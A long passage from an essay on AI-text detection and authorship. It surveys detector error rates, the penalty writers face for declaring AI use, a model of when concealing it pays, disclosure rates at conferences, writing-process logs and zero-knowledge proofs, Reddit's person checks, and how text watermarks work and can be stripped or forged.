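More recent tests of commercial detectors haven't found a gap of this kind. In applications from before ChatGPT, the admissions study found no evidence that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often than domestic ones, or those who had to take an English test more often than those who didn't. Emi and Spero also reported a low error rate on essays by Asian learners of English, although that figure comes from the company that sells the detector. Turnitin reported a significant gap only for texts below its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The essays in the admissions study were 250 to 500 words long, so its result may not hold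 for short comments. Applicants to a competitive American master's programme probably also write better English than many people who post online.

False-positive rates vary widely among free detectors. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers. The manuscripts came from an editing company where one of the three researchers works. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false-positive rates ranged from nearly zero for Binoculars to 100% for a tool that looks only at how predictable each word is. Four of the 13 flagged nearly every manuscript. The study has no comparison group of native speakers, so it can't show how much of the error is bias against non-native speakers and how much is general inaccuracy.

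Park and colleagues also tested a version of every manuscript that a native-speaking human editor had corrected. After this editing, one detector's false-flag rate rose from 25% to 32%, and another's fell from 17% to 8%. Professional editing therefore does not reliably protect writers from a poor detector.

There is much less evidence about autistic writers. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* mentions anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake autistic writing for AI-generated text. Straight Arrow News describes a 2025 study in which detectors flagged neurodivergent people's writing more often, but that study tested OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector, not Pangram. Illingworth's complaint about Substack's scan may be right for autistic writers, but confirming it would require testing the detector Substack uses.

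### People and chatbots as detectors

In the admissions study, five admissions officers also judged 100 essays. An officer would have given an AI essay a higher AI rating than a human one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating. The researchers didn't know for certain who wrote the essays and used GPTZero's verdict as the truth, so the 70% measures how far the officers agreed with GPTZero.

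Practice with chatbots seems to make people much better at recognizing AI-written text. In 2025, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer asked people who often use ChatGPT for writing to judge whether 300 articles were written by AI. The majority vote of five such readers misjudged only one. Few forums could have five experienced people read every post, but a moderator could ask for a second and third opinion on a handful of disputed cases. Experienced readers can also explain what made them suspicious, and the author can respond.

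Chatbots used to be poor detectors. In Desai and colleagues' comparison of models over time, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, judged the origin of the prose correctly 55% of the time. GPT-5.2, from 2025, reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%. In their larger comparison, Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human documents and caught 97% of the fully AI-written ones, matching Pangram. GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly as accurate and cost $27 per 1,000 documents, against $376 for Pangram at its standard price. In May 2026 critics mocked the literary magazine Granta for asking Claude whether AI had written a prize story. The story's author was cleared of misconduct and won the overall prize. Desai and colleagues think Granta was only a few months early in asking a chatbot. A reader who uses a free chatbot may still get a much less accurate answer.

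### What vendors advertise

In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which acts against misleading advertising, brought a case against Workado, a company that had advertised its AI detector as 98% accurate. The commission said that Workado had trained the detector only on academic writing, and that in tests it was 53% accurate on general text. The settlement bars Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence.

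A vendor can mislead buyers with a true number. The RoBERTa detector in Jabarian and Imas' test caught about 99% of AI passages, but it also flagged 95% of the human ones, so across both groups it was right about half the time. Buyers need to know both how often a detector misses AI text and how often it flags human text, measured on texts like those they plan to scan, along with the detector version and test date.

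### Where a score is good enough

The best commercial detectors are accurate enough to show that a model shaped the wording of several hundred words of ordinary English prose. They can also estimate how much of a large collection is AI-written, with the kind of correction Visokay and colleagues made. They are poor at certifying that a person wrote something, because an unflagged text may come from a new model or a rewriting tool, or it may be too short or in a language the detector handles badly. A "human-written" badge that requires only a clean scan is therefore weaker evidence than a "mostly AI-written" label, even if both come from the same detector.

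Detectors are hardest to rely on when a flag leads to a penalty. In 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used Pangram to screen every submission to its position paper track and rejected 178 (18.4%) without review. If Pangram is as accurate on papers as on Nakajima and Mizuno's abstracts, it probably flagged no more than one paper written without AI among the roughly 970 submissions. But NeurIPS may well have rejected authors who let a model polish their English and missed others who used a newer model or a rewriting service.

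Researchers who tested commercial detectors call them "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts" in an announcement from the University of Florida (2026). One of the researchers, Patrick Traynor, objects to using the tools to make judgments in these contexts because people's careers depend on the outcome. His objection holds for judgments based on a score alone, but a high score from a good detector still gives an editor a sound reason to ask the author how the text was produced.

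## Why writers do not declare AI use

Editors, sites and journals that ask writers to declare AI use rely on honest answers. In most experiments, people who admit to using AI fare worse than people who don't mention it, and writers seem to expect this.

### The penalty for honesty

In 2025 Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll of Duke University published four experiments with more than 4,400 people. According to Dolan (2025), in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, 497 of them imagined doing a task at work with either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace. They also said they would be less likely to tell anyone how they had done it.

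They were right to worry. Another 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from a colleague or no help, and rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than both other groups. Help from a colleague didn't lower the ratings in the same way, so the raters weren't simply marking people down for needing help. The employee's age, gender and job made no difference.

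In the hiring experiment, 1,718 people chose between a candidate who used AI every day and one who never did, and their pay depended on how well the candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to pick the non-user, while frequent users preferred the daily user. In the last experiment, the penalty disappeared when the job was a digital task that suited AI, such as sending personalised emails. *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024) had already suggested that the penalty may make employees less willing to admit AI use.

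Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona studied how disclosing AI use affects trust. Verdict, a business technology magazine, reports that they ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor graded with AI. Investors trusted a firm 18% less if its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less if the designer disclosed it.

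Disclosing AI use reduced trust even when disclosure was compulsory. The loss was smaller among people with a favourable attitude to technology, but it didn't disappear. Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use. So a writer who is sure to be found out should declare it, but one who probably won't be has a reason to stay silent.

The penalty could arise because people expect AI-assisted work to be worse. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) tested this by showing 1,026 engineers identical code and changing only what they were told about how it was written. Engineers who believed AI had helped rated the author 9% less competent, and the penalty was larger for female and older authors.

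The penalty also depends on the kind of text. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes experiments in which people criticised AI use most when it replaced effort in personal relationships, and much less when it helped with code or schedules. People would presumably judge an AI-drafted condolence letter much more harshly than an AI-drafted software manual.

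Nobody knows whether the penalty will fade as AI use becomes normal, but one recent study suggests it may not. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people judged advertisements for invented family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent, and the effect was stronger among younger participants.

### Which admissions cost something

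In most of these experiments, raters judged employees, doctors or designers they had never met. Reif cautions that the effect may be weaker when the evaluator already knows the person's work. Longtime newsletter subscribers are in that position.

Findings on texts are more mixed. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), readers saw news articles with no note about AI, a one-line note or a detailed one. Only the detailed note reduced their trust and their willingness to subscribe. Both notes led more readers to check the sources, which is arguably the purpose of a declaration. About two-thirds of participants still said they preferred the detailed version, so readers' stated preferences are a poor guide to how they will react.

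A study of machine-learning experts found no penalty for disclosing AI use. The experts rated three versions of a paper's abstract, one written by people, one written by a model and one edited by a model. Those who knew which was which rated all three higher than those who had to guess, and they chose the edited version most often. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, alongside others in which readers marked down AI-generated writing more than AI-edited writing. They then ask whether AI reviewers make the same distinction.

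Some conferences now require authors to declare AI use and also use AI in reviewing. Between 23 October and 5 November 2026, the team took 150 real submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and changed only the section on AI use. Six AI reviewers rated each paper with several versions of that section, producing 23,652 reviews. The table gives the range across reviewers of the average change in rating, compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI.

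| What the statement said AI had done | Change in rating on a scale from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Checked grammar and polished the writing | −0.07 to +0.13 |
| Wrote code and edited the text | −0.03 to +0.09 |
| Gave feedback on methods and helped with the analysis | −0.05 to +0.05 |
| Planned and ran experiments and drafted the text, with authors reviewing each step | −0.48 to +0.03 |
| Did everything | −4.12 to −0.22 |

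None of the changes in the top three rows is statistically significant. Three of the six reviewers significantly penalised papers for declaring an AI agent that ran experiments, and all six penalised them for declaring an AI author. A fraction of a point can matter for a paper near the cut-off. The team simulated a conference that accepts the best 27.4% of papers and let one accepted paper at a time declare the use of an agent. With the three reviewers that penalised agents, the paper usually lost its place 8 to 18 percentage points more often after this declaration than after a second review with an unchanged statement.

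Some of the difference may come from wording. Of the statements admitting AI use, only the one for the AI author didn't say the authors took responsibility for the content, which may explain part of its penalty. The team also tested only one wording for each level, and its agent statement was blunter than most real ones. In the sample of real statements, authors tend to write that AI "assisted" with experiments, which could describe almost any share of the work.

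Leysen and colleagues argue that a reviewer who doubts AI-run experiments should check the code and data instead of lowering the rating. That seems right for a reviewer who has time. But a blog post usually comes with no code or data to check, so trusting it less may be a reader's only sensible response to learning that an AI wrote the argument.

### When hiding pays

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) uses five quantities to model mathematically a writer's choice of whether to declare AI use. In the model, a site requires writers to label AI-generated work, runs an imperfect detector, and penalises writers it catches leaving the label off. The model also covers images and video, but the reasoning is the same for text.

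| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v | Quality of the AI text, where a human-written text has quality 1 |
| f | Share of that value readers keep once they know the text is AI-written |
| b | Chance that the site detects an unlabelled AI text |
| k | Share of the remaining value that readers keep if the writer is caught hiding it |
| p | Fine for being caught, in the same units as v |

A writer who declares gets fv, the value of the text after the readers' discount. A writer who conceals gets the full v if the detector misses the text, which happens with probability 1 − b. If the detector catches it, the writer gets fkv − p. The site takes the same percentage of the value either way, and the AI costs the same to use, so neither affects the choice. Concealing pays more when

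b(fkv − p) + (1 − b)v > fv

which rearranges to

f < (v(1 − b) − bp) / (v(1 − kb))

If AI text is as good as human text (v = 1), the site catches 60% of unlabelled AI texts and imposes no fine, and readers value a caught text at 80% of what they would if it had been declared (k = 0.8), the threshold is 0.77. A writer whose readers would keep 70% of the value of a declared text gets 0.70 by declaring and about 0.74 by hiding. If readers would keep 80%, the writer gets 0.80 by declaring and 0.78 by hiding. Changing the detection rate or the fine moves the threshold a lot.

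| Chance of detection | Fine | Concealing pays if readers would keep less than |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 99% of the value |
| 60% | 0 | 77% |
| 60% | 0.3 | 42% |
| 95% | 0 | 21% |

The experiments on trust give a rough idea of f. If a 16% to 20% drop in trust means that readers keep about 82% of the value, then, without a fine, hiding AI use benefits the writer only when the chance of detection is below roughly one half. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because trust in a professor isn't the same as the value of a blog post.

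A writer's chance of being caught is also lower than a detector's catch rate, because not every text is scanned. The best commercial detectors catch about 97% of fully AI-written English text, but if a journal scans one submission in 20, the chance is about 5% however good its software is. Almost every writer then does better by hiding AI use. The journal would need a penalty of more than three times the value of the text to make declaring worthwhile for the writer whose readers keep 82%. A ban from publishing there might be that severe, but a request for a correction wouldn't be.

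### Why a platform may go easy on concealment

Writers can also write the text themselves. Wu, Zhang and Mehra illustrate their model with a site that takes 30% of the value and a writer for whom producing a text by hand costs 0.5. Suppose also that AI cuts this cost by four-fifths, with 60% detection and no fine as before. Writers with f below 0.06, whose readers dislike AI most, then write by hand. Those between 0.06 and 0.77 use AI and hide it, and those above 0.77 declare it. The model assumes that writers are spread evenly over the scale, so about 70% of them hide their AI use.

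A fine of about 0.3 stops all concealment in this example. Writers below roughly 0.43 go back to writing by hand, and the rest declare their AI use. The site also earns the most at this fine, because its income is a share of what readers think the content is worth. Without the fine, many texts lose much of their value when the detector exposes them, though readers would value them fully if people had written them.

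When AI text is worth much more to readers than human text, labelling or exposing it destroys value that the site would have shared in, and a fine mostly discourages good material. In the example, the best fine falls to zero when AI text is about 1.5 times as good as human text. From about 1.3 times, the site would earn more by dropping the declaration rule and labelling only what its detector finds. Better detection then reduces profit, because it exposes more texts that readers would have enjoyed. In the model, platforms therefore gain from leniency when AI text is clearly better than human writing, but do better with a strict rule when the two are equally good.

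Wu, Zhang and Mehra also find that compulsory declarations always leave writers as a group worse off, even when the site benefits. Writers can therefore have a reason to oppose such rules without wanting to deceive anyone.

The case for leniency depends on readers never becoming suspicious. In the model, they give an unlabelled text its full value even when most unlabelled texts come from AI. Real readers who learned that a site was full of undeclared AI text would probably value everything on it less, including the human writing, and some would cancel their subscriptions. A site that expected this would have a reason to keep fining writers after AI text became good.

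### If clearing your name costs something

The model also assumes that the site recognises every wrongly flagged human text after an appeal, and that appealing is no burden to the writer. This simplification matters a lot because the detector makes both kinds of error at the same rate. At 60% accuracy, it flags 40% of human-written texts, whose writers would then have to appeal.

If appeals never succeed, an honest writer can lose money. In the original example, a writer whose readers would keep half the value of an AI text makes a profit of 0.2 by writing by hand. Without appeals, the detector wrongly exposes this writer 40% of the time. Readers then discount the text as if they had caught a liar, and the site adds its fine of 0.3. The average value of the text falls from 1 to 0.64, and the writer's share falls to about 0.45, which is less than the 0.5 the text cost to write. Part of this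 loss comes from the fine, which was meant for people who hide AI use.

Current commercial detectors are much better than this. They wrongly flag roughly one ordinary text in 10,000, so the average harm to honest writers would be tiny. Wu, Zhang and Mehra took their pessimistic view of detectors from studies published in 2023. But the few people affected may not get their appeal. The writer whose story won the Caine Prize was still waiting for a ruling when the case last came up, and an appeal that ends in "could not confirm" doesn't fully restore the text's value. The assumption is reasonable for a site with a good detector and moderators who answer messages, but it could be badly wrong for a poetry magazine with a free detector.

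### How many writers declare

Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, searched 16,300 economics working papers (papers circulated before journal publication) from 2023 to October 2026. In 1,167 of them (about 7%), the authors stated that they had used generative AI. The share rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about one in five in the latest months.

Fourie also ran a detector of AI-like economics prose on the papers. Only about one in eight flagged papers declared any AI use, which suggests that many authors don't disclose it, although the detector measures only resemblance to AI prose and can be wrong. Only about one in seven papers that declared AI use was flagged, which is unsurprising because roughly four in five declarations reported help with coding, data or analysis, which doesn't show in the prose.

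Economists writing alone declared AI use more often than teams did in Fourie's raw data, and when Fourie compared papers by the same economist, team size made no detectable difference. Fourie's model instead predicts that economists who fear personal blame will declare more readily with co-authors, because "we used AI" doesn't reveal who did and each author's share of the stigma shrinks as the team grows. Stigma may still matter, because teams also contain more people who might object to a declaration, which could cancel the benefit of sharing the blame.

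Disclosure rules increase declarations of AI use, but by very different amounts. Most leading journals had guidance on generative AI by 2024, and many asked authors to declare its use. Leysen and colleagues cite an estimate by He and Bu that for each journal paper that declared AI use in early 2025, about 40 showed statistical signs of it.

Authors declare AI use more often at computer science conferences. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found declarations in 40% of the papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing, and in 64% of those submitted to ICLR 2026. EMNLP let authors declare in the paper or in a submission checklist, while ICLR encouraged a separate section. ICLR made that section compulsory for 2027. Leysen and colleagues read the sections of 160 randomly drawn submissions and found none in which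 the authors claimed to have used no AI.

A compulsory section produces a statement, but the statement needn't be informative. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same declaration, word for word, in 95 different ICLR submissions from authors who had nothing obvious in common. It says that a language model only refined the language and had no part in the ideas or the experiments. This may be true of some of the 95 papers, but nobody who copied it was describing their own work. (Pangram flags the declaration itself as AI-generated.)

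### Readers want more than writers think necessary

Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, asked 727 Americans to each imagine a situation in which someone wrote a text with AI's help. Some imagined being the reader and others the writer, and all said whether it was necessary to declare the AI use. The situations differed in how much of the AI's output the writer kept, how much the writer steered the model, how much effort they put in, and whether they could have produced something similar without AI.

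In the team's baseline scenario, people who imagined themselves as the writer had about 80% lower odds of thinking a declaration necessary than people who imagined themselves as the reader. If 80 in 100 readers thought one necessary, only about 45 in 100 writers would. The same kind of people played both roles, so the gap comes from the role they imagined rather than from differences in character between people who write and people who read.

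In the baseline case, the writer lets the model take the lead. When the writer instead had a clear plan and steered the model towards it, readers were much less likely to want a declaration, and writers were slightly more likely to offer one. The team estimates that the gap between readers and writers then almost disappears. The two groups therefore disagree most when the model decided what the text would say, which is when readers have most reason to care.

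Both groups were more likely to want a declaration if the writer had used the output nearly word for word, or couldn't have written something comparable alone. The writer's effort made no significant difference, nor did whether the text was a job application, a tutorial or a story. Both groups were judging imagined cases, and people may behave differently when their own names are on the text.

### Lying and honest doubt

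Some authors who don't declare AI use are lying, and others sincerely believe they have nothing to declare. The two are hard to tell apart afterwards because the rules leave so much to judgement. In a survey by Mohapatra and Pruthi, 109 computer scientists rated how necessary a declaration is for each of 21 tasks, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Generating artificial data scored 4.0, proposing hypotheses 3.5 and writing code 3.0. Drafting parts of a paper scored near the middle, and improving its readability scored below 2.5. Opinions on the same task varied widely. Of 65 leading conferences, 35 had a policy, and none of the four main professional societies' policies specified what a declaration should contain.

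Loi (2026), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, describes how honest scholars come to underreport their AI use. An author may be unsure whether months of discussing an argument with a chatbot qualify as "substantial" help if they later rewrote all the prose. They may remember the rewriting better than the early conversations, and come to think of the chatbot's part as scaffolding they took down. They may also compare themselves with people who paste in whatever a model produces, and feel that their own use hardly counts.

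Loi's last example is closer to deception. An author who writes that "AI tools were consulted during drafting" has obeyed the rule while telling the reader almost nothing, and may well have chosen the phrase for that reason. Loi adds that the pressure to understate AI use should be strongest for the most important work, where a stigma would harm the author most. The argument is plausible, but Loi offers no data for it.

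People who are honestly unsure whether to declare AI use can also declare it when they don't need to, as some did on the EA Forum. Someone trying to deceive readers would have no reason to add a needless declaration.

A clear question should help people who are unsure whether to declare AI use, but do little about people who lie. At ICLR, every paper in the sample had a declaration once authors were required to fill in a section, which is consistent with many authors having previously been unsure or simply forgotten. But norms also changed during that year, and 61 of the 160 statements admitted only to help with tasks such as language, formatting and literature searches. Some of those authors may have gone from declaring nothing to understating their use.

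Mohapatra and Pruthi propose to reduce the doubt by giving authors a template and sorting tasks into three groups, for which a declaration is compulsory (such as proposing hypotheses), recommended, or optional (such as polishing the text). A template would probably have helped authors who left out a statement that readers expect. In the survey, 71% of researchers wanted authors to state that they take responsibility for the work, but only 23% of the ICLR declarations and 2% of the EMNLP ones did so.

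### What a declaration is good for

A declaration can record things that no detector could find in the text. According to Fourie's own paper, Claude Fable coordinated the revision and edited the text, Gemini 4 Argon drafted it, and GPT-6 Astra helped with code and documentary checks. A detector might have identified the prose as machine-written, but it couldn't have shown which system did what, or that AI had helped with the code.

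A declaration also commits the author to a specific claim about how the work was written. If chat logs or a co-author later show that a model wrote a chapter, an author who signed a statement that no AI was involved can't easily say the rules were unclear, as an author who had said nothing could. The Authors Guild's signed promises work in the same way, and where the law requires a declaration, a false one may also have legal consequences. A vague declaration loses most of this effect because it's hard to prove false.

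Declarations can also protect honest authors. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that an author who described their AI use in advance has evidence of its extent if a detector later leads a conference to accuse them of breaking its rules. If an author declares that a model polished the English and the paper is then flagged, the declaration already explains the flag, whereas an explanation first given after an accusation could be an excuse.

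This protection is weaker for someone who used no AI. They can declare that in advance, but so can someone who is lying, and a detector's flag would cast equal doubt on both statements. An editor would need other evidence, such as drafts, to tell them apart.

Declaring AI use could also prejudice reviewers against honest authors. A researcher who states that a model translated the paper reveals that they probably aren't a native English speaker. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding such statements during review. Leysen and colleagues consider hiding the whole declaration from AI reviewers, while still requiring authors to submit it.

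Keeping declarations private in this way would remove much of the penalty, and so a motive for hiding AI use. A conference can do this easily, because it can publish the statement after accepting the paper. The approach suits a newsletter much less well, because its readers are the ones who want to know, and they decide whether to subscribe as soon as they have read the text. Amazon also keeps the declarations it collects from publishers hidden from readers, which the Authors Guild has complained about.

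## Evidence recorded while text is written

An editor who doubts an author's declaration can ask for drafts, but many authors have only the final file. Other evidence has to be recorded while the text is being written. A writing program can log how the text was written, a website can check that a person is at the device, and a language model's developer can watermark the model's output as it is generated. These methods don't depend on differences between human and AI writing, so they avoid the overlap between the two that limits detectors.

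### What a writing log contains

*HUMANLY* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Humanly, an open-source writing platform that researchers released in July 2026. Whoever sets up a document, such as a teacher or the writer, first decides whether the writer may paste text, how long they have to write, and what the built-in AI assistant may do. The assistant can be off, only polish selected text, only answer questions, or do both. The writer then works in Humanly's editor, which logs 27 kinds of activity, including typing, deleting and replacing text, copying and pasting, leaving and returning to the window, and using the assistant. The software also warns of odd patterns, such as text added unusually fast.

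At the end of a session, the writer can get a certificate with the log, a replay, the rules that applied, and the amounts of text typed, pasted and taken from the assistant. Humanly signs the main fields cryptographically, so a reader can check whether anyone has altered them. A log like this can show that a model polished only the second paragraph, which a detector can't reliably do. The team also tried the AI assistant in GPTZero's extension for Google Docs, and GPTZero's own scan rated the assistant's text as human.

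An AI agent that controls a browser can type a text one character at a time, so Humanly has a detector that examines the rhythm of the keystrokes, including pauses, and the editing. In a test, people and an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 20 minutes to write short essays. The detector flagged none of the 17 human sessions and 17 of the agent's 20. With so few human sessions, the true rate of false flags could still be as high as about 16%.

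None of this catches a person who reads a chatbot's answer off a phone and types it in. The keystrokes are human, so the typing detector should pass them. If the chatbot is on the same computer, the log shows that the writer left the window, but not which program they opened. A replay with few changes might look suspicious, but a careful cheat can add some. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a writer can copy from another device or dictate a model's text, and say that a certificate is not a verdict on authorship.

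Readers may trust it more than that. Thirty people who looked at sample certificates rated the fairness and trustworthiness of the evidence 4.36 out of 5 on average. Thirty people who had written in Humanly rated the writer's side of the system 3.73, partly because the recording made some of them uneasy.

### Proving that a session looks human without showing it

Writers have good reason to be uneasy about having their keystrokes recorded, because keystroke timing can identify a person, and researchers have linked it to stress, fatigue and early Parkinson's disease. EU data-protection law can treat it as sensitive biometric data. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (Condrey, March 2026) proposes a way for writers to keep this data to themselves. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is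 true without revealing anything else. The writer proves, roughly, that they have a record of the writing session that passes certain checks, and the record never leaves their computer.

The writer's program closes a checkpoint every 30 seconds and summarises the typing since the last one in 12 measures, such as how irregular the gaps between keystrokes were. Meanwhile the computer runs a long chain of calculations. Each one needs the previous result, so extra computers can't finish the chain sooner. The program then seals the private values and proves that they pass four checks.

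| Check at each checkpoint | What it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen links in the chain of calculations are correct | Inventing an hour of writing in a few seconds |
| Each typing measure is within three standard deviations of the average typist's | Software that types unnaturally |
| At least 25 seconds have passed since the previous checkpoint | Squeezing or reordering the session |
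| A digital fingerprint ties together the previous checkpoint, the latest edits and the sealed typing measures | Attaching somebody's real typing to a different text |

The sealing uses a commitment, which works like a locked box. Nobody else can see the value inside, and the writer can't swap it later. To commit to a time t, the program picks a secret random number r and publishes

C = gᵗ × hʳ

where g and h are fixed public values. Any time could have produced the same C with a different r, so C reveals nothing about t. Dividing the commitment for one checkpoint by the commitment for the one before gives

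C₂ / C₁ = g^(t₂ − t₁) × h^(r₂ − r₁)

which is a commitment to the gap between them. If the checkpoints came 600 and 630 seconds into the session, the program can prove that the gap was at least 25 seconds without revealing the 600, the 630 or even the 30. It handles the typing measures in a similar way, proving that each one is in the allowed range. The checker learns only whether each checkpoint passed and how long the session claims to have lasted. On a recent laptop, the prototype needed 23 seconds to prove an hour of writing, and checking one proof took about 8 milliseconds.

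The cryptography protects the data well, but the four checks are fairly easy to pass. In Condrey's own simulations, a forger who knows the allowed ranges passes almost every time. Two further checks test whether the 12 measures fit together and how they change over time. These cut a forger's chance of passing a checkpoint to 67–74%. Condrey multiplies this chance over an hour of checkpoints and gets less than one in a trillion.

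That calculation assumes that failing one checkpoint fails the whole session, and the same rule would apply to honest writers. Under Condrey's assumptions, each of an honest writer's 12 measures is in range 99.7% of the time, so all 12 are in range at about 97% of checkpoints. If checkpoints were independent, an honest writer would pass all 120 in an hour only about 2% of the time (0.968^120). A workable system would have to forgive some failures, which would also help forgers. In practice, failures would probably repeat in the same people, as detectors' errors do, so ordinary typists would pass much more than 2% of the time, while unusual typists would fail repeatedly.

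Condrey also tests for retyping, since people revise more when composing than when copying. Revision made up about 23% of the activity in a collection of student writing, compared with 2% for people copying a text. With a cutoff based on how varied the edits are, the test wrongly rejected 4.1% of genuine writers and accepted 6.3% of retyped texts. If 100 of 1,000 submissions were retyped, it would catch about 94 of them and also reject about 37 honest writers, so more than a quarter of the rejections would be wrong. The test cannot distinguish someone typing up their own handwritten draft from someone retyping a text they didn't write. It also requires the writer to disclose some statistics about the edits outside the zero-knowledge proof.

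A cheat who knows about the test can type each sentence badly and then correct it. They can also write some paragraphs themselves and paste AI-written ones between them, and Condrey concedes that the proposal doesn't solve this. All the forgers were simulated, so nobody yet knows how well real people would do. Condrey, whose company Writerslogic works on such tools, proposes trials with at least 200 writers and independent attackers. Even a perfect version would show only that a human composed the text, not which human, so an author could still pay a ghostwriter.

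### What recording costs the writer

The allowed ranges come from typical typists. Older people, people with motor or visual impairments, and people who write in non-Latin scripts are more likely to fall outside them. In Condrey's simulations, widening the range from two to four standard deviations cut accuracy from 96% to under 92%, so widening it to include these writers makes forgery easier. Someone who dictates, as Neel Nanda does, produces hardly any keystrokes.

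The writing also has to happen inside the tool. Humanly doesn't record what someone writes on paper, in an email to themselves or in another word processor, and a novelist who finished a manuscript last year can't now create a record of how it was written. Someone who drafts in several places and pastes the text into the tool would have a record full of large pastes, even if they wrote all of it themselves.

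Condrey's proposal assumes that an institution requires the proof and treats a refusal as a failure. A writer who objects to being recorded would then be treated like one who cheated. Zhu and colleagues warn that routine recording can turn into surveillance, and that writers should know what a tool logs, who can see it, how long it is kept and how to appeal. I expect such records to be most useful to writers who choose to keep them. If a detector wrongly flags their essay, a record of an hour of false starts and rewrites is much better evidence than a declaration, because few people would bother to fake one for an ordinary blog post. But a writer who has no record shouldn't be worse off for it.

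### Reddit's check for a person

Person checks require much less. Under the scheme Reddit announced in March 2026, most users never see one. Engadget reports that Reddit prompts an account only if it shows signs of automated posting or other bot-like behaviour, and may restrict the account if it fails. For now, the user responds with Face ID (Apple's face unlock) or a passkey, which is a cryptographic key on their device that they usually unlock with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. The check happens on the device, so Reddit doesn't need to know who the person is.

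This shows that somebody could unlock the device when Reddit asked. It doesn't show that the same person wrote the earlier posts, or that software won't write the next ones. It also doesn't show how many people are behind the accounts, because one person can control several and unlock a device for each. Reddit is considering World ID, which is meant to give each person a single credential. That would make it harder to run many accounts, but people would first have to let the company behind it, run by Sam Altman, scan them with a device called an orb. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, says he favours systems in which "account information, usage data, and identity never mix".

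Huffman called writing with AI annoying but expects it to be part of how people communicate. Reddit's sitewide rules allow AI-written posts, so passing its person check doesn't show that a person wrote the account's posts. Certifiers' identity checks don't show who wrote a text either, although they do attach a name to the author's promise. A person check is better suited to stopping one operator from running thousands of accounts, which may reduce the amount of AI-written text on a site without identifying any of it.

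### How a text watermark works

A watermark can reveal the retyped essay because it is in the choice of words, which stays the same when someone copies the text by hand. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence beginning "The weather today was cold and…", where the next word could equally well be "overcast" or "grey". A model normally settles such choices with a random number. With a watermark, the number is calculated from a secret key and the few words before. The choice still looks random to a reader, and the model doesn't favour either word overall. But anyone with the key can repeat the calculation and see how often the text contains the word the calculation selects.

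Suppose a passage contains 20 places where the model had two equally good words. Unedited watermarked text matches the key at all 20. A person writing without the key would match it at about 10, and would match all 20 by luck in only about one text in a million. If someone rewrites 10 of those places in the watermarked text, the 10 untouched ones still match, and about five of the rewritten ones match by chance.

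| Two-way choices | Rewritten afterwards | Matches with the key | Chance that a human text matches as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | none | 20 | about 1 in a million |
| 20 | half | about 15 | about 2% |
| 200 | half | about 150 | less than 1 in a trillion |

Real text carries less evidence per word than this example, because the choices are seldom evenly balanced and changing one word disturbs the calculation for the next few. But the example shows why length matters so much. In the EU, developers have to watermark text of more than 200 tokens (word pieces), or roughly 150 words. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the drafters set this threshold after discussions with the main companies.

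Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a watermarking method from Google DeepMind. DeepMind tested the method by watermarking some of the answers from its chatbot Gemini. Users gave the watermarked answers a thumbs up or down about as often as unwatermarked ones, though critics had worried that watermarks would make AI writing worse.

Text is hard to watermark where the model has little choice of words. In the title of Newton's *Principia*, for example, "Principia" can only be followed by "Mathematica", so that word can't carry a watermark. Computer code has the same problem. If Claude only corrects the grammar of a person's essay, its changes will often be too sparse to detect, although Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that proofreading can sometimes trigger a mark. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so an article that someone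 wrote unaided in Portuguese would come out fully watermarked in English.

A match is strong evidence that a particular company's model worked on the text, but it doesn't prove misconduct. It doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* also warns that attackers can make text without a watermark appear to carry one. With some skill, someone could use this to frame an honest writer.

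A missing watermark proves much less than a detected one. Each company has its own key, so a test for Claude's watermark finds nothing in text from Gemini. Paraphrasing also removes the watermark, and CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, reports that the developer Guillaume Meyer released a tool said to strip it from Claude's text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists watermarks for all its recent models and several older ones, but says six of the older models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control randomness.

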